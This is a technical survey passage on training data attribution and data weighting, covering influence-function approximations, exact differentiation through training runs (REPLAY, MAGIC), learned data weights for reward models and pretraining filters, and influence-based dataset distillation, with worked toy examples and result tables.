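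Hataya and Yamada (2023), in *Nyström Method for Accurate and Scalable Implicit Differentiation*, approximate the inverse Hessian without iteration. Most curvatures of a trained network are close to zero, so a few columns of the Hessian may contain most of its information. They pick $c$ columns at random and use the Nyström method to approximate the whole matrix as $H_c$. They then add a small constant $\rho$ to the diagonal, and an algebraic identity reduces the problem to inverting a $c\times c$ matrix. If memory is limited, they can process the columns in smaller groups, which takes longer but gives the same answer.

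For a Hessian without negative curvature, they prove that the error in the hypergradient is at most a constant times

$$\frac{1}{\rho}\cdot\frac{e}{\rho+e}$$

where $e$ is the largest curvature in the difference between $H$ and $H_c$. If the chosen columns miss a direction entirely, the method treats it as flat. With $\rho = 0.1$ and a missed curvature of 0.4, the inverse in that direction comes out as 10 instead of 2, an error of 8, exactly what the expression gives. A truncated Neumann series makes the opposite mistake and underestimates the response in flat directions.

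### Factors for each layer

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) replaces the layer's block of the Hessian with the Kronecker product of two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. Inverting the product only requires inverting the two matrices. The method assumes that layers don't interact and that a layer's inputs are independent of its output gradients. EK-FAC adds another pass over the data to correct the estimated curvatures, though *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) found that this didn't clearly improve its influence scores.

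A developer can compute the factors once and reuse them for every query (a prediction or loss to be explained). This has made EK-FAC practical for language models with billions of parameters. But its assumptions are only approximately true, and running it for longer doesn't reduce the resulting error.

Wang and colleagues' method, ASTRA, combines EK-FAC with the Neumann series. It uses EK-FAC to compute a first estimate of $H^{-1}\nabla F$ and to rescale each later correction, so that steep and flat directions converge at more similar rates. On four datasets, the best step size for the plain series ranged from 0.01 to 1, while ASTRA used 0.01 throughout and usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, ASTRA's linear datamodeling score was 0.6 when averaged over several trained models, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. A poor approximation of the inverse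 therefore caused much of the apparent weakness of influence functions in that setting.

Even storing the training gradients is difficult for very large datasets, so many methods compress them. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), LoRIF stores each compressed gradient as a product of small factors, which makes gradient-based attribution possible for models with 70 billion parameters.

Compression reduces accuracy. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, tested a compressed influence method called LoGra on a language model with half a billion parameters that they had fine-tuned. LoGra's average linear datamodeling score fell from 0.18 to 0.14 when the numbers stored per example were cut from 18,432 to 1,152. Their own method scored 0.26 with 384 numbers per example and no gradients. It is a text encoder trained to predict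 the results of 10,000 fine-tuning runs, so it uses few resources per example but requires a lot of computation beforehand.

### Differentiating through the whole run

Differentiating through training requires neither convergence nor an invertible Hessian. One method, forward-mode differentiation, updates $r_t$ alongside the parameters. It needs little extra memory, as Gunn (2026) notes in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*. But it differentiates with respect to one data weight at a time, so 50,000 weights would need 50,000 passes.

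Reverse-mode differentiation works backwards from the target loss and obtains the derivatives for all the weights in one pass. Let $\Delta_t$ be the derivative of the final target loss with respect to the parameters at step $t$, so that $\Delta_T=\nabla F(\theta_T)$. For ordinary gradient descent, each backward step computes

$$\Delta_t = (I-\eta H_t)\,\Delta_{t+1}$$

and adds $-\eta\,\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta_t)^\top\Delta_{t+1}$ to the influence of every example $i$ used at that step.

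For instance, if we train the three-number model from $\theta=0$ for two steps of size 0.25, the parameter goes to 1.5 and then 1.875, where the slope of the target loss is 0.875. Going backwards through the steps, we find that the second contributes 0.766 to the influence of the 5 and the first contributes 0.273. The total is 1.039, already close to the influence of 1 at the end of full training.

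The backward pass needs the states of training in reverse order. Saving them all takes too much space, and Engstrom and colleagues estimate that naive automatic differentiation would require terabytes even for MNIST. Their algorithm, REPLAY, saves only a few states and reruns training to recover the others:

1. Divide the run into $b$ segments, train once, and save the state at the start of each segment.
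2. Go to the last segment, rerun it from its saved state, and divide it in the same way.
3. Repeat until a segment is short enough to hold in memory, then differentiate backwards through it.
4. Delete those states and continue with the segment before it.

For a run of 1,024 steps, setting $b$ to 2 means saving about 20 states and running training about 11 times, while setting it to 32 means saving about 64 states and running training about 3 times. Each rerun has to reproduce the original exactly, so the order of the data and every other source of randomness must be fixed. The resulting derivative accounts for everything the optimiser does, including how Adam, a common optimiser, rescales the step for each parameter.

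### Training that gives useful derivatives

When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training, many of the derivatives were infinite and most were useless for optimisation. Even a correct derivative is of little use if a tiny change in the data changes it completely. Engstrom and colleagues call training "metasmooth" if the derivative changes only slightly after a small change in the data weights, or in whatever else the outer level controls.

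Measuring this requires training three models: one on the original data, one after a small random change, and one after twice that change. Each parameter moves between the first model and the second, and again between the second and the third. The score compares the directions of these two movements, giving more weight to parameters that moved further. It is 1 if the directions always agree and −1 if they never do.

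For an image classifier, widening the network, scaling down its final outputs and moving its normalisation layers in front of the nonlinear functions improved the score. These changes reduced accuracy slightly but made the hypergradients much more useful. The smoother the training, the more an optimiser could change the validation loss by adjusting the training images.

### One derivative for every subset

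In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) apply REPLAY to the data weights. The resulting hypergradient contains the exact influence of every training example on one query in one run. If $h(w)$ is the target loss after training with weights $w$, removing a set of examples $S$ changes it by approximately

$$h(\mathbf{1}-\mathbf{1}_S)-h(\mathbf{1}) \;\approx\; -\sum_{i\in S}\frac{\partial h}{\partial w_i}(\mathbf{1})$$

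where $\mathbf{1}_S$ is 1 for the examples in $S$ and 0 for the others. The derivatives don't depend on $S$, so a single hypergradient gives a prediction for every possible subset. Predicting the effect of removing 500 images just means adding up 500 stored numbers.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random 1% subsets of CIFAR-10 and retraining a classifier with the same random seed. The rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For fine-tuning Gemma-2B it was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes in loss correctly, whereas the estimates from EK-FAC and TRAK were wrong by orders of magnitude.

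Part of the gap arises because MAGIC predicts what would have happened to one particular model with all its randomness fixed, while older methods usually aim to predict the average over many random seeds. Wang and colleagues tested ASTRA against such averages, with half the training data removed, and it scored around 0.5 in many settings. These scores aren't directly comparable with MAGIC's.

Each MAGIC query takes 3 to 5 times as much compute as training the model, or 15 minutes on one GPU for the CIFAR-10 classifier. EK-FAC and TRAK take 20 to 100 times as long to answer a single query, but their total time stays roughly constant as queries are added. MAGIC's grows in proportion to the number of queries, so 1,000 separate queries would take about 250 hours. Learning data weights avoids this problem because it has only one target loss, which can be an average over thousands of held-out examples,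 so it needs only one replay per outer step.

### Sketching the answers to many queries

Chen and colleagues reduce the computation needed for many queries by combining their losses. Because differentiation is linear, one replay for the loss on query A plus twice the loss on query B gives A's influences plus twice B's. They use a limited number of such combinations to estimate the full matrix of influences, which has one row per query and one column per training example.

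Each replay returns one vector of $n$ numbers. The method approximates every row of the matrix by the closest combination of the vectors measured so far. This requires the dot product of each unknown row with each new vector, and one forward-mode pass computes these for all queries at once.

The choice of combinations depends on the goal. One of their algorithms, MAGE, is designed to reproduce the whole matrix, so it focuses on the queries with the largest influences. The other, SPELL, weights all queries roughly equally, which suits the linear datamodeling score. The table shows average scores for 500 queries after removing 1% of the training data. For the language model, Chen and colleagues computed attributions only for the fine-tuning data, which was 2,048 passages from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories.

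| Method | Replays | Image classifier (CIFAR-10) | Language model (TinyStories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random combinations | 50 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MAGIC, one query at a time | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |

SPELL is better than random combinations, but with a fifth of the replays it achieves only about half of MAGIC's score. MAGE reproduced the CIFAR-10 matrix with an error of 16% using 100 replays, but its linear datamodeling score was only 0.34. In a larger test with 1,000 images, a quarter of the queries accounted for more than 99% of the matrix's total squared size. A method can reproduce the rows for those queries almost perfectly and still capture little of the others. The length of a query's gradient predicts its rank by total influence almost exactly, so a developer can detect such an imbalance before running any replays.

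### Exact for one run and for small changes

These successes came from short training runs of 2,000 steps for Chen and colleagues' image classifier and 256 for their language model. Lee and colleagues trained a language model with 86 million parameters from scratch on web text and arithmetic for 30,518 steps, and tried MAGIC on it. The derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% at each backward step. Over the whole run, that compounds to a factor of more than $10^{52}$, while 32-bit floating-point numbers can't exceed about $3\times10^{38}$. Nearly 45% of the scores were infinite or undefined. Limiting the size of the derivative during the backward pass removed the overflow, but the linear datamodeling scores for two seeds were only 0.22 and 0.17, little better than chance.

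Shorter stretches worked much better. For a model with 152 million parameters, the scores were between 0.86 and 0.99 on four stretches of 100 steps each. With the smaller model, one stretch of 400 steps scored −0.08, but the batches were also smaller, so length may not be the only cause.

Even an accurate score may apply only to the run that produced it. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, the rank correlations between runs ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Ilyas and Engstrom propose averaging over seeds to predict how a newly trained model would behave, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues did with unrolling. Each seed then needs its own training run and replays.

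Larger changes to the data can also make the predictions less accurate, as they did in the three-number model. In Chen and colleagues' tests, MAGIC's CIFAR-10 score fell from 0.91 to 0.78 when they removed 5% of the images instead of 1%, though the TinyStories score stayed above 0.99.

Removing a whole category of data can have effects that aren't apparent from the individual scores. Part of Lee and colleagues' arithmetic data was worked examples in the same format as the test. Over 100 steps, some of these were among the most helpful blocks and others among the most harmful, and their average score was close to zero. But when the researchers deleted all the worked examples and trained for eight epochs, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they deleted the same number of blocks at random.

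## One round of scores compared with repeated optimisation

The simplest way to use influence scores is to compute them once, keep the examples with the best scores and train a new model on those. Methods that learn data weights recompute the scores after each small change to the weights, often over many training runs. Because influences change as the data change, the two approaches can start from identical scores and end with very different training sets.

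Suppose we can keep only one value in the three-number model. At equal weights the 0 has the most favourable influence, −0.667, so a single round of scoring would keep it. Training on the 0 alone gives a target loss of 0.5, the same as training on all three values. If we instead remove one value at a time and recompute the influences after each removal, we remove the 5 first. With 0 and 1 left, $\theta$ is 0.5, which is below the target of 1, and the influences become +0.125 for the 0 and −0.125 for the 1. The 0 helped only while it offset the 5, so we remove it next, which leaves the 1 and a target loss of zero.

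### Effects that do not add up

To predict the effect of removing several examples using one round of scores, we have to add their scores together. In the small model, removing the 0 raises the target loss by 1.5 and removing the 5 lowers it by 0.375, so the predicted effect of removing both is a rise of 1.125. In fact the loss falls by 0.5, because $\theta$ lands exactly on 1. Adding the influences predicts a fall of 0.333, which is closer, although the influences were wrong about each removal separately. So even knowing every leave-one-out effect exactly wouldn't be enough to predict the effect of removing several examples together.

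Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Most Influential Subset Selection* that, for linear regression, choosing the examples with the largest individual effects can miss the set whose removal changes a prediction most. One reason is that effects can cancel. Two examples may each raise the prediction when removed alone, but removing both may raise it less than removing just one of them.

The other reason is amplification, which is easiest to see with duplicates. If the training values are 0, 1, 5 and 5, $\theta$ is 2.75. Removing one 5 lowers it by 0.75, to 2, and removing the other lowers it by a further 1.5, to 0.5. For $c$ copies of an example, each with leverage $h$, Hu and colleagues show that removing all of them has

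$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times the effect of removing one. With two copies and a leverage of 1/4, that is 3 times. The ratio grows without limit as $ch$ approaches 1, so a cluster of similar examples can matter a great deal even if each one has a modest score.

The same numbers in reverse show diminishing returns. Starting from 0 and 1, adding one 5 raises $\theta$ by 1.5, and adding a second raises it by only 0.75. But identical examples have identical scores, so a method that keeps the highest-scoring examples will keep every copy. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, found that subsets chosen this way for small models were concentrated in a few classes and did worse than random subsets.

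Their remedy is to include the curvature of the target loss. Let $u_i = H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta^*)$ be the predicted parameter change when example $i$ is removed, and let $u_S$ be the sum of these changes over a group $S$. With summed losses, the predicted change in the target loss is

$$\nabla F^\top u_S + \tfrac{1}{2}\,u_S^\top H_F\,u_S$$

where $H_F$ is the Hessian of the target loss. The first term is the usual sum of influences. The second contains a contribution from every pair of examples, which is positive if they push the model in similar directions and negative if they push in opposite ones. When adding examples instead of removing them, the first term changes sign and the second doesn't, so each candidate incurs a penalty for resembling those already chosen. For classifiers, Heo and colleagues show that similar inputs with the same label are redundant, while similar inputs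 with different labels complement each other.

They used this rule to choose instruction-tuning data for Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B. The rule gave the best results on five of seven tasks, in a setting where ordinary influence-based selection did worse than random. It still needs only one round of gradients, because it reuses the same $u_i$ throughout the selection.

That saving can reduce accuracy because the predicted parameter changes still rely on the original Hessian. For removing the 0 and the 5, the extra term moves the prediction from −0.333 to −0.278, slightly further from the true value of −0.5. The formula predicts that $\theta$ will fall by 1/3, but it actually falls by 1. With the correct change in $\theta$, the prediction would be exact.

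### When one round is enough

Sums of influences can nevertheless rank groups of real data very well. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) trained logistic regression models on five datasets and built 1,700 groups per dataset, each with 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. They tried to make the task hard by grouping examples that shared a feature, had similar gradients or all had a strong influence in the same direction. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was still between 0.89 and 0.99.

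The predicted sizes were much less accurate, and usually too small, because the Hessian still includes the removed examples, as it did for single removals. Koh and colleagues got much better predictions in most cases by using the Hessian of the remaining examples, but this requires a new inverse for every group. (The exception to underestimation was groups whose removal lowers the test loss, like the 5 in the small model.)

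The method also worked for natural groups. In a dataset of sentence pairs written by crowdworkers, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of each worker's examples was 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre of text. The number of examples a worker wrote did not predict that worker's influence. Koh and colleagues could not fully explain why the method ranked groups so well, and they constructed artificial cases in which the predicted effect had the wrong sign. They tested only convex models, so the result may not carry over to neural networks.

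One round of scores is therefore often enough to compare a few predefined groups, such as the contributions of different data suppliers. Searching for the best possible subset is harder because the search tends to find the subsets whose scores are most wrong. Hu and colleagues point out that influence estimates can correlate strongly with actual effects and still miss the most influential example, since the errors are largest for examples with high leverage. Removing one example at a time and rescoring the rest partly fixed this in their experiments, including those with neural networks.

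Rescoring is also useful when the data don't exist yet. In *GUILD*, Dass, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use influence to decide which demonstrations people should record for a robot. They average the influence of the demonstrations for each task, collect another batch for the task with the highest average, and then recompute everything, because a task becomes less valuable once the robot has enough examples of it. In simulation and on real robots, this worked better than experienced roboticists' choices.

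### Learning weights for 155,577 preferences

Driss and colleagues compared repeated optimisation with methods that score each example once. All seven authors are affiliated with Hiddenweights or with Arena, which supplied the preference data, so a replication by an unconnected group would be valuable. Their reward model started from a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open language model from Alibaba. The target was the 6,796 technical comparisons reserved for learning the weights.

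Updating the weights only once per training run would be slow, so they divided each run into segments, ten in the main comparison:

1. Train through one segment with the current data weights.
2. Compute the derivative of the target loss with respect to those weights, differentiating through that segment only.
3. Update the weights and continue training from the current parameters.
4. After the last segment, return the model to its initial parameters, keep the weights and start again.

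This gives ten rounds of updates per run, but the derivative misses any effect an example has after its segment ends. In the main comparison, each update moved a weight up or down by 0.1, whatever the size of the derivative. Every judgement appears once per run, so ten runs can change its weight by at most 1.

Driss and colleagues scored every judgement once with each competing method (TRAK, TracIn and influence functions). They kept between 10% and 99% of the judgements and repeated those so that every model trained for the same number of steps. The table also shows how often the preferred answer was the shorter of the two, which was 40.3% of the time in the full dataset.

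| Scoring method | Test loss, keeping 90% | Test loss, keeping 10% | Shorter answer preferred, keeping 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.619 | 1.023 | 45.3% |
| Influence functions | 0.627 | 1.764 | 57.2% |
| TracIn | 0.643 | 1.739 | 80.6% |

Learned weights reached a loss of 0.578. A model that gave every answer the same score would have a loss of 0.693, so all three methods did much worse than guessing when they kept only a tenth of the data.

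Driss and colleagues suggest that answer length may be part of the reason. Their main text describes a skew towards longer responses, but the appendix figures show that the selected pairs increasingly favoured the shorter response. A reward model trained on such pairs might learn to prefer short answers in general. Length can't be the whole explanation, because TRAK's selection had nearly the same mix of lengths as the full dataset and still gave a loss above 1, and influence functions did slightly worse than TracIn even though their selection was much less skewed. Repeating the same tenth of the data ten times may also have contributed to the poor results.

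Learned weights beat the best selection method on all four datasets, by 0.041 on the full dataset and by 0.025 to 0.033 on the three smaller ones. The exact gaps are uncertain because each selection result comes from a single run. In a separate experiment with the same training and target data, learned weights reached 0.557, which differed from the headline result by 0.021.

Learned weights differ from a single round of scores in being both graded and repeatedly updated. The compute figures help to separate these two effects. With 77,000 judgements, learned weights became competitive for the compute they used only in the fourth run, after 58 GPU-hours. With 30,000 human judgements and 10,000 that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users, they became competitive only in the fifth run, after 49 GPU-hours. Before that, some option that used less compute did at least as well.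 Graded weights alone evidently weren't enough, and a developer with compute for only two or three training runs would probably do better with a single round of scores. The compute totals somewhat favour the scoring methods, since they leave out the search for the best fraction to keep and the training of the models used for scoring.

Repeated weighting also made model-generated labels more useful. Google's Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human judgements 68% of the time. When all labels had equal weight, adding 110,000 of Gemini's to 45,000 human ones gave no improvement over the human labels alone, but with learned weights the mixture did better than either source.

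### Adding and removing copies

Engstrom and colleagues use repeated hypergradient steps to select a dataset instead of weighting it. Each example has a count, the number of copies in the training set. They train with the current counts and compute the effect of giving each example slightly more weight at one late training step. Then they add a copy of some examples with a favourable derivative, remove a copy of some with an unfavourable one, and train again. An example whose count has fallen to zero can return later.

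They tested this on DataComp-small, a competition in which entrants choose training data from 12.8 million captioned web images. The organisers fix the training procedure and the model, CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. The new method's lead over the previous best entry was about as large as that entry's lead over training on all the data, and the method took the lead within a few steps. However, it had an advantage over general quality filters, because its target data came from the training portions of most of the 38 test tasks.

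They also selected instruction-tuning data for Gemma-2B and compared the results with those of LESS, which scores each example once by its estimated influence. BBH tests reasoning, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

| Training data | BBH accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 270,679 examples | 35.2% | 41.2% |
| Selected by LESS | 35.2% | 41.8% |
| Selected by repeated hypergradient steps | 36.7% | 42.5% |

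The gains are modest. The gain of 1.5 percentage points on BBH is about 14 of the 920 test questions, which could easily be chance. The MMLU result is more reliable because the test has 18,721 questions.

### Optimise a rule, then score once

A learned scoring rule, like Grangier and colleagues' weighting network, can combine the two approaches: repeated optimisation fits the rule, which then needs to score each example only once. Driss and colleagues tried a very simple rule:

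$$w(z) = \log\!\big(1+\exp(a^\top\phi(z)+b)\big)$$

Here $\phi(z)$ is a list of 4,608 numbers that an existing text-embedding model produces from the prompt and the two answers. The logarithm keeps the weight positive. The only learned parameters are $a$ and $b$, which together contain 4,609 numbers. On about 45,000 judgements, the rule gave losses similar to those from learning a separate weight for each judgement.

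Driss and colleagues learned the rule with the half-billion-parameter model, then used the resulting weights to train reward models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. All of them beat their counterparts trained with equal weights, and so did models trained on the full 155,577 judgements, most of which had not been used to learn the rule. The individually learned weights also transferred to the larger models.

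For the chatbot ranking mentioned earlier, a weighting rule learned on 50,000 comparisons raised the rank correlation on unseen chatbots from 0.648 to 0.915. Learning each weight individually raised it to 0.925. Training a reward model directly on the ranking objective had worked badly, which suggests that some goals are more useful for choosing the data than for training the model.

*DataRater* (Calian, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) applied the same idea to pretraining. The rule is a language model with 50 million parameters that scores each piece of text. While the rule is being learned, its scores determine the weights within each training batch, and the goal is to lower the loss on held-out text from the same dataset. Afterwards, the researchers discard the lowest-scoring text. The best share to discard was 10% for C4, a carefully filtered web dataset, 50% for a less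 filtered version of it, and 75% for the Pile, a mixed collection with little filtering. Low-scoring text included scanning errors, tables of numbers and private encryption keys.

Calian and colleagues then trained models of four sizes, from 50 million to 1 billion parameters, on the filtered data. Performance improved in 73 of 84 comparisons. For the largest models, filtering saved up to 46.6% of the compute needed to match ordinary training, after subtracting the compute used for scoring. Learning the rule took 58.4% as much compute as training one such model, so even in the best case there is a net saving only if the rule is used for at least two models. Filtering C4 helped very little, presumably because it had less bad text to remove.

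These two projects seem to disagree about how far back to differentiate, but they tested different ranges. Driss and colleagues compared single steps with a full run of 234 and found that differentiating through single steps harmed performance significantly, which they suggest may explain some earlier disappointments with learned weights. Calian and colleagues tried one, two, four and eight steps and found that two worked about as well as more. That plateau doesn't rule out a benefit from hundreds of steps. A crude derivative may also do less harm to a rule than to individual weights, because a rule averages the errors over many similar examples.

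### Overfitting the target set

Repeated optimisation can eventually overfit the target set. Suppose that the held-out value of 1 in the small model was unusually low, and that 1.5 would have represented future data better. Measured against 1.5, the loss is 0.125 with equal weights. The first hypergradient step from earlier reduces it to 0.039, but the second raises it to 0.115, even though both steps reduce the loss on the target set.

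Both research groups saw overfitting as they repeated the optimisation. Engstrom and colleagues adjusted 270,679 counts using only 57 target examples for MMLU and 23 for BBH. The gap between the loss on those examples and on separate validation examples widened as the optimisation continued. Driss and colleagues' second target set was 3,000 comparisons on sophisticated prompts from Arena users. When they learned weights for the full dataset with this target, the first few updates improved the test loss and later ones made it worse.

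The number of weights per target example is a poor guide to the risk of overfitting. When Driss and colleagues used the technical questions as the target, they had about 23 weights for each target comparison, and the test loss fell almost continuously from run to run. The ratio was the same when they combined 60,000 human judgements with 10,000 flagged ones and used the Arena prompts as the target, yet that experiment overfitted noticeably. This may be because the Arena prompts already resembled the training data, so there was less real improvement to make before the optimiser began to fit noise.

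A theoretical result by Driss and colleagues also suggests that the risk of overfitting the target examples is smaller than the number of weights implies. The weights can affect the target loss only by changing the model, and the training data limit which models are possible. In their simplified regression problem, the predictions depend on only two coefficients, however many subsets the method searches. A few target examples can then be enough to choose a good subset, even though training on them directly would overfit. The proof assumes that the method finds the best subset of a given size, which hypergradient steps may not do.

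In practice, the main protection is to stop early, using data not used to compute the derivatives. Driss and colleagues reserved 100 examples for this. Engstrom and colleagues computed each derivative on a random half or quarter of the target set and used the validation examples to shortlist three steps from each run. They then chose among these by accuracy on all available examples, including the target ones, because the validation sets were too small to rely on alone.

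With such precautions, a small set of examples can be more useful as a target than as training data. Driss and colleagues tested three ways to use a fixed number of technical comparisons: adding all of them to 33,000 general judgements, using all of them as the target, or using 250 as the target and training on the rest. The last option gave the lowest test loss at every size they tried.

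## Synthetic data methods that use influence as the objective

Most distillation methods match gradients, parameters or features, and are connected to influence only because their derivatives share some of its factors. Four recent methods use influence explicitly but measure it on different things. *Dataset Distillation by Influence Matching* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the influence of a synthetic set with that of the real one. *Influence-Guided Diffusion for Dataset Distillation* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses influence to steer an image generator. *Not All Instances Are Equally Valuable* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses influence to weight the real images that an existing distillation method tries to match. Thrush and colleagues reward a language model according to the measured influence of each text it writes.

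### Influence Matching

Tan and colleagues define influence as a change in the trained parameters instead of a change in a target loss. If $\theta^*_D$ is the result of training on the real dataset $D$, the influences of removing and adding a set $Z$ are

$$\mathcal{I}_{-Z} = \theta^*_{D-Z}-\theta^*_D \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathcal{I}_{+Z} = \theta^*_{D+Z}-\theta^*_D$$

They look for a synthetic set $S$ whose addition offsets the removal of the entire real set:

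$$\min_S\;\big\|\,\mathcal{I}_{-D}+\mathcal{I}_{+S}\,\big\|$$

Replacing $D$ with $S$ would leave the trained model unchanged if the two shifts cancelled and such shifts were additive. This objective compares where training ends, unlike gradient and trajectory matching, which compare the course of training.

Measuring either shift exactly would mean retraining the model, so Tan and colleagues estimate both from checkpoints of a single training run on the real data. At step $t$, let $\eta_t$ be the step size, and let $G^t$ and $H^t$ be the gradient and Hessian of the loss on the set in the subscript. Their estimate for adding $Z$ is

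$$\mathcal{I}_{+Z} \approx \sum_t \frac{\eta_t\sum_{k\ge t}\eta_k}{|D|}\Big(H_D^t\,G_Z^t + H_Z^t\,G_D^t\Big)$$

and the estimate for removing $Z$ is the same with a minus sign. It needs only Hessian–vector products and no inverse.

The printed formula is wrong even for a single step of gradient descent. After one step, an extra example has changed the parameters by $-\eta\,G_Z/|D|$, which is proportional to the step size. Every term in the formula contains a product of two step sizes, so it omits the example's direct effect. Suppose we train the three-number model on the average loss, starting from $\theta=0$, for one step of size 0.3. The average slope is −2, so $\theta$ moves to 0.6. Adding a fourth value of 4, with the same weight of 1/3 as the others, adds −4/3 to the slope, so $\theta$ moves to 1 instead. The true effect is +0.4, but the formula gives −0.18.

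The expression in brackets does appear if training lasts for two steps. Evaluating everything at the starting point and keeping terms up to $\eta^2$, the effect of adding $Z$ is

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\Big(-2\eta\,G_Z + \eta^2\,(H_D\,G_Z + H_Z\,G_D)\Big)$$

The $\eta^2$ part corrects for the way each set shifts the parameters and so changes the other set's gradient. The printed estimator has the form of this correction but omits the main effect. Tan and colleagues state the formula as a theorem without a proof, and the loss they minimise also omits the main effect, so it is unclear whether the paper contains a misprint or the method works this way.

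They also give an upper bound on the estimator's error, but it is too loose to be informative when $Z$ is the whole dataset. One term of the bound is then $T^2g$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $g$ is the largest gradient norm. But $T$ steps of size $\eta$ can move the parameters by at most $T\eta g$. For 1,000 steps of size 0.01, that is $10g$, while the error bound is above $1{,}000{,}000g$.

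Even with the missing term restored, a first-order estimate can't describe the removal of every real example. At a minimum of the training loss, the examples' gradients add up to zero, so the influence formula predicts that removing all of them changes nothing. In the three-number model, the predicted shifts in $\theta$ from removing the 0, the 1 and the 5 are +0.667, +0.333 and −1. Their sum of zero is correct for any equal reduction that leaves the weights above zero, since the average is 2 whether each weight is 1 or 0.01. But when the weights are zero, there is nothing to train on, and $\theta$ stays at its starting value. The true shift is therefore the starting parameters minus the trained ones, which a developer can calculate without an estimator.

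If the predicted shift from removing $D$ is zero, the objective only requires that adding $S$ doesn't move the trained model. With a neural network, any images labeled with the trained network's own outputs meet this requirement, because their gradient at the trained parameters is zero. Tan and colleagues start from real images labeled this way, so most of the useful signal must come from earlier checkpoints.

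The printed loss can still produce good synthetic sets. Apart from constants, each checkpoint contributes

$$H_D\,G_S + H_S\,G_D - 2H_D\,G_D$$

which is zero if the synthetic and real sets have the same gradient and the same Hessian. In effect, this is a kind of gradient matching that also compares curvature. For a single synthetic value $s$ in the three-number model, the expression equals $2-s$. It is therefore zero at the right answer, even though neither half of the objective correctly estimates a shift in $\theta$.

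On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 categories, ten synthetic images per category gave 31.5% accuracy, 4.7 percentage points more than NCFM, which matches feature distributions. Fifty images per category gave 33.8%. The lead on CIFAR-10 was smaller, about 0.7 points at both ten and fifty images per category.

On CIFAR-100 with fifty images per category, the Influence Matching objective alone gave 52.2% accuracy, compared with 32.1% for the original gradient matching and 47.7% for the original trajectory matching. However, NCFM reached 54.7% and a later version of trajectory matching reached 55.0%. Influence Matching overtook them, with 57.4%, only after Tan and colleagues also started from real images, learned the labels, and moved from early to late checkpoints as distillation progressed. They adapted the last of these techniques from the later version of trajectory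 matching.

### Steering an image generator

A diffusion model generates an image by starting with random noise and removing a little of it at each step. Chen, Du and colleagues change only this sampling process, without retraining the model. They want each generated image to lower the loss on the real images of its category as much as possible, and they measure this with TracIn, the sum of gradient dot products over several checkpoints.

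Averaging the score over all the real images of a category is the same as using their average gradient. Let $\bar g_e$ be this average at checkpoint $e$, and let $g_e(x)$ be the gradient of the generated image $x$. Chen, Du and colleagues compare only the directions of the two gradients, which keeps the strength of the signal stable:

$$G_I(x) = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\eta_e\Big(1-\cos\big(\bar g_e,\,g_e(x)\big)\Big)$$

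Here $\eta_e$ is the learning rate at the checkpoint and $E$ is the number of checkpoints. The influence enters at each guided sampling step:

1. Predict the finished image from the current noisy one, because the checkpoints come from a network that has never seen noisy images.
2. Compute $G_I$ for the predicted image and differentiate it with respect to the noisy one.
3. Take the usual denoising step, adjusted slightly to lower $G_I$.
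4. Adjust the result again to make it less similar to its closest match among the images already generated for that category.

The last adjustment is necessary because every generated image in a category is optimized toward the same average gradient, which encourages near-duplicates. The pairwise penalty of Heo and colleagues serves the same purpose for selected images.

The checkpoints should come from a network trained on the synthetic set, since that is where the images will have their effect. Retraining a network at every sampling step would take far too long, so Chen, Du and colleagues use checkpoints from a small convolutional network trained on the real data. They keep a checkpoint only when the average gradient's direction has changed enough since the last kept checkpoint. In one case this left four checkpoints, from epochs 0, 4, 11 and 40. On ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet with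 ten easily distinguished categories, four checkpoints chosen this way gave better results than ten at regular intervals.

The next table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 network trained on 100 generated images per ImageNette category. The second generator, Minimax, is a version of the first that its developers had already fine-tuned to produce representative and diverse images for distillation.

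| Guidance | Pretrained generator (DiT) | Fine-tuned generator (Minimax) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 81.3% |
| Influence only | 79.1% | 85.1% |
| Diversity only | 80.7% | 82.8% |
| Both | 84.4% | 86.0% |

For the pretrained generator, diversity guidance alone helped more than influence guidance alone, and using both helped by more than the sum of their separate gains. Influence guidance mattered more for the fine-tuned generator, whose images were already varied. A random selection of 100 real images per category gave 82.0%. The unguided generators did worse than this, and the best guided one did 4 points better. The full dataset gave 95.3%.

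On full ImageNet, with fifty images for each of the 1,000 categories, guidance raised accuracy from 52.9% to 59.8% for the pretrained generator and from 58.6% to 60.3% for the fine-tuned one. All these images had soft labels, the probabilities that a ResNet-18 trained on the full dataset assigns to each category. Part of the accuracy therefore comes from information in the labels, with or without guidance.

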